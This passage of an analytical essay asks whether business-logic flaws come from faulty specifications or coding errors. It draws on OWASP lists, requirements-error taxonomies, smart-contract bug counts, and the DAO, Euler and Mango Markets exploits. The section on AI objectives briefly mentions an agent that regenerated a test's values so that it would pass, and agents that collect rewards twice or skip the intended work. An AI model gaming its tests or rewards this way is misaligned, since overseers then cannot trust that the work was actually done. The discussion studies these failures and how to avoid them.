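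SecurityBrief UK's *OWASP unveils first top 10 business logic abuse threats list* (2025) lists the classes OWASP published in June. Class 1, lifecycle and orphaned transitions flaws, includes login sessions that still work after the process they belonged to has ended. Class 4, sequential state bypass, covers skipped steps, and class 7, transition validation flaws, covers steps that go ahead without a proper check. Other classes include missing permission checks, race conditions (where the result depends on which of two simultaneous actions finishes first) and repeats of operations that should take effect only once.

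According to Cybersecurity Magazine, the project drew on real examples and ranked the classes by frequency, impact and exploitability. The classes overlap, and OWASP puts a leak of customers' locations at the phone company O2 in two of them. The names and order also differ between versions. Wallarm, the security company that Novikov runs, has an *OWASP Top 10 Business Logic Abuse* labelled with the same year, in which resource quota violation is class 7. It was class 10 in June. Novikov says that attacks on business logic do not fit existing taxonomies, but MITRE's notes suggest that many of them do.

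Rashid and Rath (2026), in *Refunded but Rewarded*, applied both lists to cashback, the share of a purchase that a card issuer pays back to the customer. They made small purchases on six accounts of their own, redeemed the cashback and then returned the goods. Three issuers handled this robustly by deducting the cashback from future rewards for as long as it took to recover it. The others had flaws:

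- Issuer A paid 5% up to about $50 a month and never adjusted it after a refund. A customer could buy goods for $1000, withdraw $50, return the goods and keep the $50.
- Issuer B fixed the reward for good at the end of each billing cycle, although many shops accept returns for 30 days.
- Issuer F let customers spend the reward within days but deducted it for refunds only at the end of the cycle. It then recovered the money only if the customer went on using the card.

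Rashid and Rath give all three flaws the same CWE number, 841, but put them in three different OWASP classes. They also state a rule that the rewards should satisfy:

B + R ≤ f(N)

B is the customer's current reward balance, R is the value of rewards already redeemed, N is spending after refunds, and f(N) is the reward the programme's published terms allow for that spending. For issuer A, f(N) is 5% of N up to the monthly limit. A customer who has returned everything has N = 0 and should have no reward, but B + R is $50.

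This rule is a requirement in Zave and Jackson's sense because it describes what should be true of customers' gains without specifying the steps the software takes. A Turing machine can represent those steps, but it does not include the owners' requirements or facts about the world, such as how long shops accept returns. Analysts can therefore use it to find a faulty transition only after someone has decided which transitions the owners wanted.

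Lists can also miss common cases. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) sorts more than 100 reports from bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In each case the software failed to check whether a user was allowed to act on a particular record. The paper compares the results with the matching entry in another OWASP list, which covers the interfaces programs use to call one another. In 11.9% of confirmed cases an ordinary user gained an administrator's access, but all three of OWASP's example attacks involve users at the same level.

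### How requirements engineers sort errors

Van Lamsweerde's textbook *Requirements Engineering* (2009) lists defects that a requirements document can contain. He treats five as the most serious, and each could occur in the shop's documents.

| Defect | Example in the shop's documents |
|---|---|
| Omission | No rule says what happens to the discount when the basket changes |
| Contradiction | One rule fixes the basket when the customer claims the discount, and another lets the customer remove items until payment |
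| Inadequacy | The rule refers to the basket when the customer claims the discount, but the owners care about what the customer buys |
| Ambiguity | "Orders over 100" does not say whether the total includes delivery |
| Unmeasurability | "The discount should encourage loyal customers" gives a tester nothing to check |

His lesser defects include noise (text with no information about the problem) and overspecification (needless detail about the solution). Lecture slides from the University of Oslo also divide common requirements defects into major and minor issues. Such lists identify the defects in a document but not their causes. An omission, for example, could come from ignorance, haste or a failure to consult someone.

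Walia and Carver (2009) classify these causes in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*. They use "error" for a mistake in someone's thinking and "fault" for the resulting defect in a document or program. One error can cause several faults, and different errors can cause identical faults.

To build their taxonomy, Walia and Carver narrowed more than 25,000 search results to 149 papers, 108 from software engineering and 41 from psychology. They grouped the errors described in these papers into 14 classes. Six concern people, including poor communication, missing participants and lack of domain knowledge. Five concern the process, such as an inadequate method of elicitation (finding out what people want). The other three concern documentation.

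They illustrate the classes with faults in two sample systems. One system manages loans, and its requirements mention only fixed-rate loans because nobody consulted a bank lender who also wanted adjustable-rate loans. In another fault from the same system, the requirements writer knows that loans above $275,000 need different treatment but writes down the same rules for all loans. Consulting more people would prevent the first fault, and the writer could correct the second by rereading the document.

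Walia and Carver tested the taxonomy in three experiments with university students. In the first, which used an earlier version, students inspected requirements documents they had written, learned about the taxonomy and inspected them again. They found many more faults the second time, but the repeat inspection alone might have explained this. The second experiment therefore added a control group that inspected its document twice without the taxonomy, and the students who used the taxonomy did significantly better on the second inspection. The third experiment added an observer and also supported the method. *Using error abstraction and classification to improve requirement quality* reports on a family of four such studies.

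The students with the taxonomy had also learned to trace faults to the thinking behind them, which may explain some of their advantage. The experiments tested whether the method helps people find faults, so they provide little evidence that its 14 classes describe the causes correctly.

*Development of a Human Error Taxonomy for Software Requirements* (Anu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reviews the literature and adds detailed classes to James Reason's division of human error into slips, lapses and mistakes. A mistake is a wrong plan, as when an analyst believes that shoppers never remove items. A lapse is forgetting part of the right plan, such as a rule about removals that the analyst meant to add. A slip is carrying out the right plan wrongly, such as typing "under 100" for "over 100". Asking the analyst can recover the intended rule after a slip or a lapse, but not after a mistake, because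 the analyst never had the right rule in mind.

Security classifications sometimes include causes too, but these are usually technical. Rashid and Rath distinguish a program with no code for refunds from one that calculates the customer's debt and then resets negative balances to zero. If the customer has already spent the reward, both programs produce the same result, but they need different repairs. This distinction locates the fault in the program but doesn't explain why someone introduced it.

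### Two flaws whose rules the developers probably knew

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets automatically. Redacted Cartel used one to manage a token, a digital asset whose owner can give someone else an allowance to move part of their holding. When a spender moves tokens, the contract should subtract the amount from that spender's allowance. Redacted Cartel's contract instead took the recipient's allowance, subtracted the amount and saved the result as the spender's, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*.

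Suppose Alice has given Bob an allowance of 10 tokens and given Eve none. Eve asks the program to move 0 of Alice's tokens to Bob. An allowance of 0 is enough for a transfer of 0, so the check passes. The program then subtracts 0 from Bob's 10 and records the result as Eve's allowance, so Eve can now take 10 of Alice's tokens.

The flaw survived several rounds of auditing before an outside researcher reported it and earned $560,000. Zhang and colleagues, who sort the bugs that automatic tools miss into seven categories, say that detecting this one requires understanding the business model. It therefore counts as a logic flaw by OWASP's rule of thumb. But the intended rule was public, since ERC-20, the standard for such tokens, defines an allowance as the amount a spender may still withdraw. The code would go wrong in ordinary use too. If Bob sent Carol 4 of Alice's tokens, the program would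 try to subtract 4 from Carol's allowance of 0 instead of Bob's 10.

Graylog, a log management program, had a similar flaw in the code that creates access tokens. A token lets its holder act as a particular user, and users with the limited "Reader" role are supposed to create tokens only for their own account. Yang and colleagues describe how the program let a caller name the new token's owner but checked permission against the caller, not the named owner. A Reader could therefore create a token for an administrator and act with the administrator's powers.

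The table below places these flaws and six others in both kinds of scheme. Rashid and Rath chose the security classes for the cashback flaws, and published advisories supply the CWE numbers for FreeScout and Graylog. The ambulance example comes from Walia and Carver, who attribute it to the author's poor understanding of the specific application. The other placements are judgements based on the published descriptions, and the owners' internal documents could show that they are wrong.

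| Flaw | CWE number | OWASP class, June 2025 | Requirements scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discount remains after the customer removes an item | 841 | 7, transition validation | Omission, perhaps because nobody analysed changes to the basket |
| Issuer A never adjusts cashback after a refund | 841 | 1, lifecycle and orphaned transitions | Omission, perhaps because nobody considered refunds |
| Issuer B fixes cashback before the return period ends | 841 | 7, transition validation | Inadequacy, perhaps from lack of knowledge about returns |
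| Issuer F pays cashback before it can deduct refunds | 841 | 4, sequential state bypass | Inadequacy, or no error if the issuer accepted the risk |
| A system marks an ambulance as busy only after sending it, so it can send it twice | 841 | 9, race conditions | Inadequacy, from misunderstanding the order of events |
| FreeScout lets an attacker set other fields of a new user's record | 841 | No clear match | Probably none |
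| Redacted Cartel's token updates an allowance from the wrong party's | No clear match | No clear match | Probably none |
| Graylog checks permission against the wrong user | 285, improper authorization | 6, missing roles and permission checks | Probably none, unless the rule was ambiguous |

The bottom three flaws look like implementation errors, but treating the label "logic flaw" as proof of a specification failure would mean counting all eight as specification failures. A flaw can get this label even when the developers had the rule right and a programmer typed the wrong variable, as with the reusable coupon.

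Nabi (2021) instead separates logical vulnerabilities, which centre on design faults, from technological faults in the implementation. This would exclude coding errors from the logical class, but an investigator would still need to know what the design was.

### When nobody wrote the rule down

A defender of the broad label could reply that the broken rule was often never written down, so the code had no specification to violate. There is some evidence for this. *Anota* (2025) presents a tool with which developers add their security rules to a program as short annotations, and describes these rules as developers' implicit knowledge. With these annotations in place, automatic testing rediscovered 43 known vulnerabilities and found 22 new ones. Yang and colleagues likewise had to reconstruct the rule behind each of the 132 flaws they studied from the advisory, the fix and the code.

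As the reply says, a missing document cannot establish an implementation error. But if every flaw without a written rule counted as a specification failure, a company could turn its programmers' mistakes into specification failures by keeping no records. The code is better evidence. Graylog's developers wrote a permission check, so they evidently knew that the program had to restrict who could create tokens. They might still have been given an ambiguous instruction, such as "Check that the user may create this token," where "the user" could mean the caller or the token's owner.

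Issuer A is a more plausible case of specification failure. The reward did not change after any refund Rashid and Rath tried, which suggests that the program had no code to adjust it. A programmer could have overlooked a written instruction to handle refunds, but it is at least as likely that nobody wrote one. Rashid and Rath tested the account as customers, so they could observe what the program did but had to infer why.

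An unwritten rule that every developer knows also differs from one that nobody has thought of, though the specification omits both. A capable colleague would apply the known rule without being told. Asking the developers what they meant would not produce the other rule, because someone would first have to notice that refunds or changed baskets matter.

### What carries over to AI objectives

The defects in van Lamsweerde's list also apply to AI objectives, because people write those too. The agent that regenerated a test's values instead of storing them exploited an omission, and Amazon's recruitment tool, which favoured people who resembled past hires, had an inadequate objective. A written code of conduct can contradict itself when two rules apply to the same case. Walia and Carver's causes also apply. The people a system affects may have no part in setting its objective, and whoever writes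 a reward formula may know little about the work it scores.

Some security classes also have counterparts in the design of rewards for agents. CWE-837 corresponds to an agent collecting a reward twice for the same task, which a designer who rewards each completed task must prevent. Sequential state bypass corresponds to an agent reaching the rewarded result without doing the work meant to produce it. Designers could use these classes as a checklist, though training may reveal loopholes that are not on any list.

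Walia and Carver's class for lack of domain knowledge fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model less well. Its examples concern people who misunderstand the world when they write the requirements, whereas in the model the designer's knowledge can be accurate until the system's optimisation makes it false.

The lists of requirements errors also have no class for deliberate departures from what someone wanted. Reason's wider scheme includes these as "violations", as Walia and Carver note in their review. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is an example. Taxonomies that help authors avoid honest errors have little need for this category, but a taxonomy of AI failures would need something like it for an agent that can tell what its user meant and does something else.

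Goal misgeneralisation does not fit even there. Suppose a robot earns reward for taking parcels to the loading bay, and throughout training the loading bay is the only room with a green door. The robot may learn to take parcels to green doors, and would then go to the wrong room if someone repainted the doors. The objective named the right place, and the program calculated the reward correctly. Nor did the robot disregard the intended goal, because it had learned a different one.

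An investigator could call the lack of variety in the doors an omission, but it was an omission from the training conditions, not from the objective. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, it most closely matches a false domain assumption about what the trained robot will do elsewhere. Training with doors of several colours might make that assumption true.

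## Counts: how many real flaws trace back to the specification

Smart contracts offer the best data for counting specification failures. Anyone can read a contract's code on the blockchain, replay the transactions that drained it and see how much money it lost. Zhang and colleagues, who described the Redacted Cartel flaw, point out that a wrong output in ordinary software is usually a nuisance rather than a security problem, but in a smart contract it usually means that somebody has lost money. People therefore report logic flaws in smart contracts that would go unrecorded in other software.

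The blockchain does not record intent, however, so somebody still has to judge it, and researchers have used very different rules for doing so.

### Bugs beyond the reach of tools

Zhang and colleagues collected 516 serious bugs from 2021 and 2022. Of these, 462 came from Code4rena, a platform where outsiders compete to find flaws in a project before its launch, and 54 came from reports on contracts already in use. The team kept the 385 that an ordinary remote user could exploit, 341 from the contests and 44 from the reports. Those 44 consist of 28 real attacks, which cost over $265 million, and 16 flaws that researchers reported for a reward.

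Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 37 detection tools and methods and counted a bug as detectable if any of them covered its type, on the generous assumption that the tools never miss. Even so, 79.5% of the bugs in each sample were undetectable. They think the main reason is a shortage of test oracles, since most tools check only a few rules that apply to every contract.

They sorted the undetectable bugs into seven categories.

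| Category | Contest bugs (271) | Exploits and reported flaws (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Price-feed manipulation | 6% | 34% |
| Erroneous accounting | 27% | 9% |
| Identifiers that are not unique | 16% | 3% |
| Updating one record but not a related one | 18% | 11% |
| Unplanned routes to a restricted operation | 9% | 23% |
| Interference between processes that should not overlap | 8% | 6% |
| Bugs specific to one contract | 16% | 14% |

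Erroneous accounting and contract-specific bugs make up 40% of the total, and Zhang and colleagues see no prospect of a general test oracle for them. The study defines erroneous accounting as the incorrect implementation of a business model's formulas, which makes it a coding error rather than a specification failure. A tool misses such an error only because nobody has supplied the right formula. The study's example of a contract-specific bug, from Redacted Cartel, was probably a coding error too.

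Price-feed manipulation is easier for a tool to recognise, yet it fits the definition of a specification failure better. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a simplified version of an attack on Deus Finance, which lost $3.1 million. The contract lends dollars against ether, a cryptocurrency. Anyone may repay a borrower's debt and take the ether if 80% of the ether's value falls below the debt. The contract calculates the price of ether by dividing the dollars by the ether in a pool where people swap the two currencies. The pool sets its exchange rate by keeping the product of its two balances constant.

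| Moment | Ether in pool | Dollars in pool | Price the contract reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 400,000 | $4000 |
| Alice has sold the pool 100 ether for $200,000 | 200 | 200,000 | $1000 |
| Alice has bought the 100 ether back | 100 | 400,000 | $4000 |

Bob has deposited 100 ether and owes $100,000. While the contract reads a price of $1000, 80% of his ether is worth only $80,000, less than he owes, so Alice can pay his debt and take ether worth $400,000 on the open market. She then reverses her trade with the pool and keeps $300,000. She does not need to be rich, because she can use a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction.

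The code here can follow its specification completely. The contract relies on the domain assumption that the pool's ratio matches the market price, and Alice makes this false for one transaction. Some developers could have known better, since the pool's operator offered a protected price query that many skipped to save on fees.

### Undetectable bugs and wrong intentions in the same sample

*What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (Groce, Feist and colleagues, 2019) classifies 246 findings from 23 paid audits by the security company Trail of Bits. One of its 22 categories, "logic", is for code that works as intended, but where the reasoning behind the intention was wrong. This category is close to the definition of a specification failure, and it contained only three findings, or 1%.

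Trail of Bits' *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* also reports the auditors' judgment that almost 49% of the findings could never be detected by a tool, even given time and money, without an unprecedented advance. That is about 120 findings, but the same audits found only three wrong intentions, so using the number of undetectable findings to estimate the number of wrong intentions would overestimate it by a factor of about 40. Many of the other undetectable findings involved ordinary problems such as missing input checks, poor documentation and bad settings.

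The figure of 1% is probably too low, because most of the other categories describe what went wrong in the program, not why. Data validation makes up 36% of the findings and access control 10%, and either kind of flaw could come from the plan or the programming. The auditors classed only six findings as slips comparable to typing errors, so they identified clear implementation errors about as rarely as wrong intentions.

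Some findings filed under other categories also look like specification failures. Nine of the race conditions concern a known problem with ERC-20, the token standard. If Alice lowers Bob's allowance from 10 tokens to 5, Bob can spend the 10 before the change takes effect and then spend 5 more. A contract that follows the standard exactly allows this. Adding these nine brings the total to 12, or 5%. Four timing findings mostly involved assumptions about the interval between events that may not hold in practice, three involved special cases that the code did not handle, and five involved traders who act on someone else's pending transaction. Adding these too brings the share to 10%, with the large categories still undecided.

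Groce and colleagues had a separate team repeat the analysis on 393 findings from two other audit companies. Tools could detect 51% and 52% of these findings, compared with slightly over 50% in the original analysis. The limit on tools therefore seems fairly stable across companies, although the frequencies of the various categories of flaws differed considerably.

The audits also hint at why developers miss these flaws. Auditors found an average of 11.1 problems per project in the fourteen projects whose developers had written extensive tests. The two projects with no apparent tests had nine and four problems. This sample is too small to show that testing is useless, and bigger projects may have both more tests and more flaws. But Trail of Bits suggests that developers write tests for the problems they can imagine, which are often not the ones that cause vulnerabilities. A test suite used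 as an AI agent's objective would have the same weakness.

### What tools have achieved since

Detection has improved without tools needing a description of what owners want. *DeFiScreener* (Cao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares a contract's functions with a library of functions that attackers have exploited before. The method flagged 98.55% of 207 attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi), meaning lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. Its warnings were correct 84.30% of the time. It also caught 14 of 17 attacks in a test meant to simulate new ones.

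The method works because projects copy each other's code. On 20 July 2023, attackers hit two projects, Utopia and FFIST, about seven hours apart through an identical function for giving away tokens. A tool with a record of the first attack could have warned the second project's owners without any information about their intentions.

Another approach uses profit as the test oracle. *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost* (Kou and Shen, 2026) describes a system called A1 that runs a candidate attack on a copy of the blockchain and reports it only if the attacker ends up richer. This suits financial contracts, where a stranger's unexplained profit is a strong sign of trouble, but most software has no such signal.

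Tools still miss many attacks. Kou and Shen cite work by Wu and colleagues in which seven detectors missed at least half of 276 real attacks that manipulated prices, balances or other economic quantities. A detection rate measures only how well a tool recognises problems. If DeFiScreener flags a price-feed flaw, the domain assumption behind that flaw is still false.

### Root causes of the largest exploits

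Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tried to establish causes directly. They gathered 337 incidents from four databases, chose 50, favoring those with large losses, and read the incident reports, code and transactions for each. The 50 incidents cost $1.09 billion in total. Each had to involve at least one flaw in a smart contract, which excluded simple thefts of passwords or keys.

| Root cause | Incidents | What it covers |
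|---|---|---|
| Economic design and protocol logic | 12 (24%) | Pricing formulas that someone can manipulate (7), parts of a system with contradictory records (4), harmful incentives (1) |
| Lifecycle and governance | 12 (24%) | Abused or stolen privileges (5), botched upgrades (4), hijacked votes (3) |
| External dependencies | 12 (24%) | Inputs that the contract did not validate (8), trust in a price feed that someone could manipulate (4) |
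| Implementation | 14 (28%) | Unsafe interaction with other programs (5), arithmetic errors (5), faulty access control (3), mishandled data (1) |

Rezaei and colleagues conclude that isolated coding mistakes cause less than a third of the losses, but the rest are not necessarily due to specification failures. At Nomad, a bridge for moving assets between blockchains, an operator mistakenly supplied a wrong value during an upgrade. The contract then treated every message as valid and lost $190 million. A better specification or more faithful code might not have prevented this.

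The top row of the table is the closest match to specification failure, since Rezaei and colleagues reserve it for contracts whose core concept is unsound even if the code runs as intended. Their main example is Euler, a lending market that lost $197 million. But this distinction is hard to apply consistently. They attribute the incidents at Conic Finance, EraLend and Sturdy Finance to the same two weaknesses, price manipulation and read-only reentrancy (one program reading another's records while they are half updated). Yet they place Conic under implementation and the other two under economic design. The 13 incidents on their list that involve price manipulation are spread over all four rows.

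The external dependencies category is also unusually broad. It includes eight incidents in which a contract accepted input without checking it, which many engineers would call a coding error. Two of the eight are the same attack on LI.FI, with the same date, loss and transactions, so the list contains 49 distinct incidents. Rezaei and colleagues also say that 19 exploits depended on a code defect alone, but only 14 incidents appear under implementation, so at least five purely technical failures must be counted under other causes.

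### Flash loans and the share of losses

In a study published in the *Journal of Financial Crime*, Tim Hall and Remo Stieger (2026) found 72 flash-loan attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion (reported in Chowdhary, 2026, *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits*). They divided these into attacks that manipulate a price feed and attacks that exploit flaws in a contract's logic. Logic exploits accounted for 28% of losses up to January 2022 and 55% afterwards.

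The two groups do not match the distinction between specification failures and implementation errors, so this does not establish a shift towards specification failure, though it looks like one. Price-feed manipulation exploits a false domain assumption but is not grouped with logic exploits. Reentrancy, one of the most damaging types of attack, occurs when an outside program calls a contract again before the contract has finished updating its records. Rezaei and colleagues generally treat reentrancy as an implementation error, but in a scheme with only two groups it presumably counts as a logic exploit.

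The trend also depends heavily on a few attacks. The largest, at $197 million, matches Euler, which was attacked in the later period. If Euler counts as a logic exploit, leaving it out would lower the logic share of losses in that period from 55% to 46%, even if every dollar in the study was lost then. Some of the money was lost earlier, so Euler made up more of the later total, and the share without it would be lower still. Logic exploits' share of attacks might have changed much less than their share of losses, or not at all.

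### How selection changes the answer

Each study counts only flaws that passed through some filter, which can change the proportions. Suppose developers introduce 100 flaws, of which 20 are specification failures and 80 are implementation errors, and their tools catch 60 of the implementation errors before release. Specification failures now make up half of the remaining 40 flaws, up from a fifth of the original 100. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have removed many detectable bugs before the study's sample began.

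Their two samples show a second selection effect. Price-feed manipulation makes up 6% of the undetectable contest bugs but 34% of those in deployed contracts. Auditors find it hard to spot. In the contests, 75% of these bugs were each reported by only one participant, compared with 54% of undetectable bugs overall. Price-feed manipulation may be common among exploits because auditors overlook it, and attackers may also favour it because it pays well. Neither percentage measures how common it is among the flaws that developers create.

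Selecting incidents by loss also skews a sample toward projects that hold the most money. These projects can afford more auditing, which may remove simple coding errors and leave subtler problems. Rezaei and colleagues note that their sample leaves out minor incidents and undisclosed failures. They did not select purely by loss, however, since two of their 50 incidents cost about $500,000 or less.

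There is no agreed total of DeFi attacks from which to draw a fair sample. Hall and Stieger counted 254 successful attacks. Rezaei and colleagues started with 337 incidents, 100 from each of three databases and 37 from a fourth, so an attack that appears in two databases probably counts twice. CSH, a research institute in Vienna, counted 1,050 incidents, and Kou and Shen analysed 901 reconstructed exploits. Impressions of how much a type of attack matters can also mislead. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023) puts thefts at $6.5 billion or more and describes flash loans as "often at the centre". Hall and Stieger, whose total for losses is similar, attribute 18% of it to flash loans.

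Even a perfect list of attacks would omit the flaws that nobody has exploited. It also wouldn't show how often developers specify rules incorrectly, because that requires knowing how many they specified correctly.

Counts also depend on how researchers define business logic. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) includes price-feed manipulation and excludes weak access control, while Cao and colleagues do the reverse. Rezaei and colleagues count 13 incidents in each of these two categories, so switching definitions could replace about a quarter of a sample without changing its size.

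Automatic rules do not remove the problem. Kou and Shen labelled an attack as price or price-feed manipulation if its public description contained words such as "price" or "inflation", but three of the attacks they then read closely changed no price. Their program also classed 15 manipulation attacks as not funded by flash loans, and a manual check showed that 12 were. They could correct these errors by checking the code. A second person classifying the flaws has nothing comparable to check for intent, so two people can agree on a category and both be wrong about what the developers meant.

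### Older counts from safety-critical software

Causes are easier to trace in spacecraft and industrial machinery because engineers usually write the requirements down. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz studied 387 software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. Here too, earlier tests had probably removed many simple coding errors.

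The UK Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems in *Out of Control*, a guide for industry. It traced 44% of them (15 incidents) mainly to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and about a fifth to changes made after the system was in service. The incidents were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would put the specification's share anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

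These counts suggest that specification failures can outnumber coding errors in carefully built and tested systems. They do not show what share of flaws come from specification failures in web shops or smart contracts, where the developers may have written no specification at all.

### What range the evidence supports

The list that Rezaei and colleagues published lets us see how much the answer depends on the definition. The rows below apply different definitions to their 49 distinct incidents, and each row after the first adds to the one above it.

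| What counts as a specification failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic design, without four incidents involving read-only reentrancy or rounding errors | 8 | 16% |
| All incidents under economic design | 12 | 24% |
| Also trust in a price feed that someone could manipulate | 16 | 33% |
| Also voting rules that let an attacker take control | 19 | 39% |
| Also inputs that the contract did not validate | 26 | 53% |

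The top row leaves out four incidents because the study classifies similar weaknesses elsewhere as implementation errors. The third row is easier to defend than the second, since a false belief about prices is a false domain assumption whether it concerns an outside feed or the contract's own formula. The bottom row is correct only if nobody had planned the missing check in any of the cases, which is unlikely. A defensible share for the largest documented exploits of 2022 to 2025 is therefore between about a sixth and a half, with a third as a reasonable central estimate. The share could still fall outside this range, because the developers' private notes could show that some of the eight incidents in the top row were coding errors, or that some of the arithmetic errors followed a faulty formula.

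The professional audits give a much lower figure, from 1% to 10%, with most findings undecided. This is compatible with the higher figure, because auditors see many minor flaws that would never lead to a large loss, and they may take their client's intentions as given. No percentage is defensible for logic flaws in general, because nobody has taken a representative sample and compared each flaw with what the developers had agreed beforehand.

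## Case reports: exploits in which the intent itself was disputed

To classify a flaw, an investigator has to know what the system's owners meant. Owners, users and exploiters can disagree about this even when the records are good, although the counts rest on the assumption that it is a fact better records would reveal. Some exploiters answer a charge of theft with the slogan "code is law". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* explains this as the theory that people may do anything on blockchain software that follows the logic of its code. If the theory is right, smart contracts cannot have logic flaws, because their owners have no intent that matters apart from the code.

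### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain with a smart contract in place of managers. In spring 2016 investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. An investor who disliked the majority's choices could "split", which meant moving a proportional share of the money to a new fund with similar rules. The contract handled a split in this order:

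1. Calculate the investor's share from their token balance and send that much ether to the new fund.
2. Pay the investor any rewards due from earlier investments.
3. Set the investor's token balance to zero.

On 17 June 2016, an attacker used their own contract to request a split from the fund. The fund's payment activated the attacker's contract, which immediately requested another split. The fund had not yet set the attacker's token balance to zero, so it sent the same share again. By repeating this reentrancy exploit, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth $50 million or more at the time.

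The next day someone who claimed to be the attacker published an open letter. The writer described the additional ether as a feature of splitting, claimed it as rightful property and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. The letter may have been a hoax, since its digital signature was invalid, but its argument did not depend on who wrote it. According to the DAO's own website, the code set the terms for investors, and no other document could add to them.

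There was good evidence that the programmers meant something else. Step 3 cancels the investor's tokens, which would be pointless if an investor could claim the same share repeatedly. The DAO's white paper also described a split as a way for a minority to get back its own portion. An engineer who treats the white paper as the specification would call the order of the steps an implementation error. But an investor who takes the website literally has to ignore the white paper and treat the code as its own specification, so nothing the code does can be an implementation error.

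The fund's rules locked the ether in the attacker's new fund for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to prepare a change to the network's software. The change moved the ether to another contract, from which investors could withdraw their money, and left The DAO's code alone. In an informal poll that weighted votes by holdings, about 87% favoured the change, though the votes represented only about a twentieth of all ether. Most of the network adopted the change on 20 July. A minority thought that no one should rewrite the results of a contract and kept running the old software. Their version became a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the coins.

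### Euler Finance: a flawed intention or a missing check

Euler was a lending market in which each account had collateral and debt. If an account's debt grew too large for its collateral, anyone could liquidate the account by taking over its collateral and a smaller amount of its debt. This discount rose as the account's condition worsened, up to 20%. Users could also take a loan and deposit it back as collateral, which increased both their collateral and their debt. In 2022 an upgrade added a function that let users donate some of their collateral to Euler's reserves.

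The following example simplifies what the attacker did on 13 March 2023. The attacker controls both accounts, and the first 30 comes from a flash loan.

| Step | First account: collateral | First account: debt | Second account: collateral | Second account: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borrows 270 and deposits it | 300 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
| Donates 80 to the reserves | 220 | 270 | 0 | 0 |
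| Liquidates the first account from the second, at a 20% discount | 0 | 94 | 220 | 176 |

The second account now has 44 more in collateral than in debt. The attacker withdraws the 44, repays the 30 and abandons the first account. Euler has gained a donation of 80 but will never recover the debt of 94, so the attacker's profit of 14 comes from the other users. Rezaei and colleagues report that Euler was solvent at 08:56 UTC and $197 million in deficit four minutes later.

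Rezaei and colleagues found none of the standard coding errors in the contract and conclude that the intention itself was at fault. However, they also attribute the attack to an "unguarded auxiliary function" (the donation function), combined with the discount and the flash loan. When a user withdrew or transferred collateral, Euler's code checked that the account could still support its debt. A donation also removed collateral, but the new function had no such check, and an audit of the upgrade missed this.

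The missing check is the better explanation. Euler's older functions show that the developers already had a rule against users making their own accounts insolvent, and it is hard to see why they would have wanted an exception for gifts. A tool such as Waler might have flagged the omission.

The discount is a better candidate for a flawed intention. Offering a larger discount on worse accounts gets bad loans off the books quickly, which makes sense when price movements cause the trouble. But it also rewards someone who ruins one account on purpose and liquidates it from another. At a discount of 10%, the second account in the example would have a surplus of only 22, so the attacker would lose money. A lower discount would not have reliably prevented the attack, though, because a larger loan against the same deposit could restore the profit. A solvency check on donations would have stopped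 the sequence at the third step.

As with the shop's discount, only the original instructions could show whether the missing check was the programmer's mistake. If it was, Euler is not a specification failure, and the strictest estimate for the largest exploits falls from eight of 49 incidents to seven. Either way, the developers already knew the rule, so Euler is poor evidence about intentions nobody has formed yet.

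Euler's team could disable the faulty function but not seize the money. They negotiated with the attacker, who denied intending to keep other people's money and returned nearly all the recoverable funds within about three weeks.

### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

Mango Markets was a trading platform that let users borrow against the value of their positions. Its software calculated that value from market prices and granted loans automatically. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used this rule to borrow about $110 million, almost everything on the platform.

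*Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases*, a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes Eisenberg's method. He opened two accounts with opposite positions in a contract that tracked the price of Mango's token, MNGO. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms, which raised its price, and borrowed against the account that had gained. When he sold the tokens, the price fell and the other account gained, so he borrowed against that one too.

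Suppose one account is long 100 million tokens at $0.04 and another is short the same amount. If the price rises to $0.84, the first account gains $80 million and the second loses $80 million, so together they are worth no more than before. But Mango assessed each account separately, so a borrower could borrow against the gain and abandon both accounts.

Eisenberg had moved the market, so the software read a genuine price. The false assumption was that the platform could sell the collateral at that price. A few large purchases can raise the price of a rarely traded token, but nobody could sell an enormous holding at the raised price.

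Four days later, Eisenberg publicly called his actions a "highly profitable trading strategy" and said they were legal. Mango's token holders had meanwhile voted for a deal that let him keep about $47 million if he returned about $67 million, and promised not to seek a criminal investigation. The victims' position on what he could keep changed within months, when Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, sued to cancel the deal, arguing that the token holders had agreed under duress.

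In 2024 a jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian acquitted him of wire fraud because there was too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false representation. He vacated the other two convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that the Justice Department could still retry him on those two charges.

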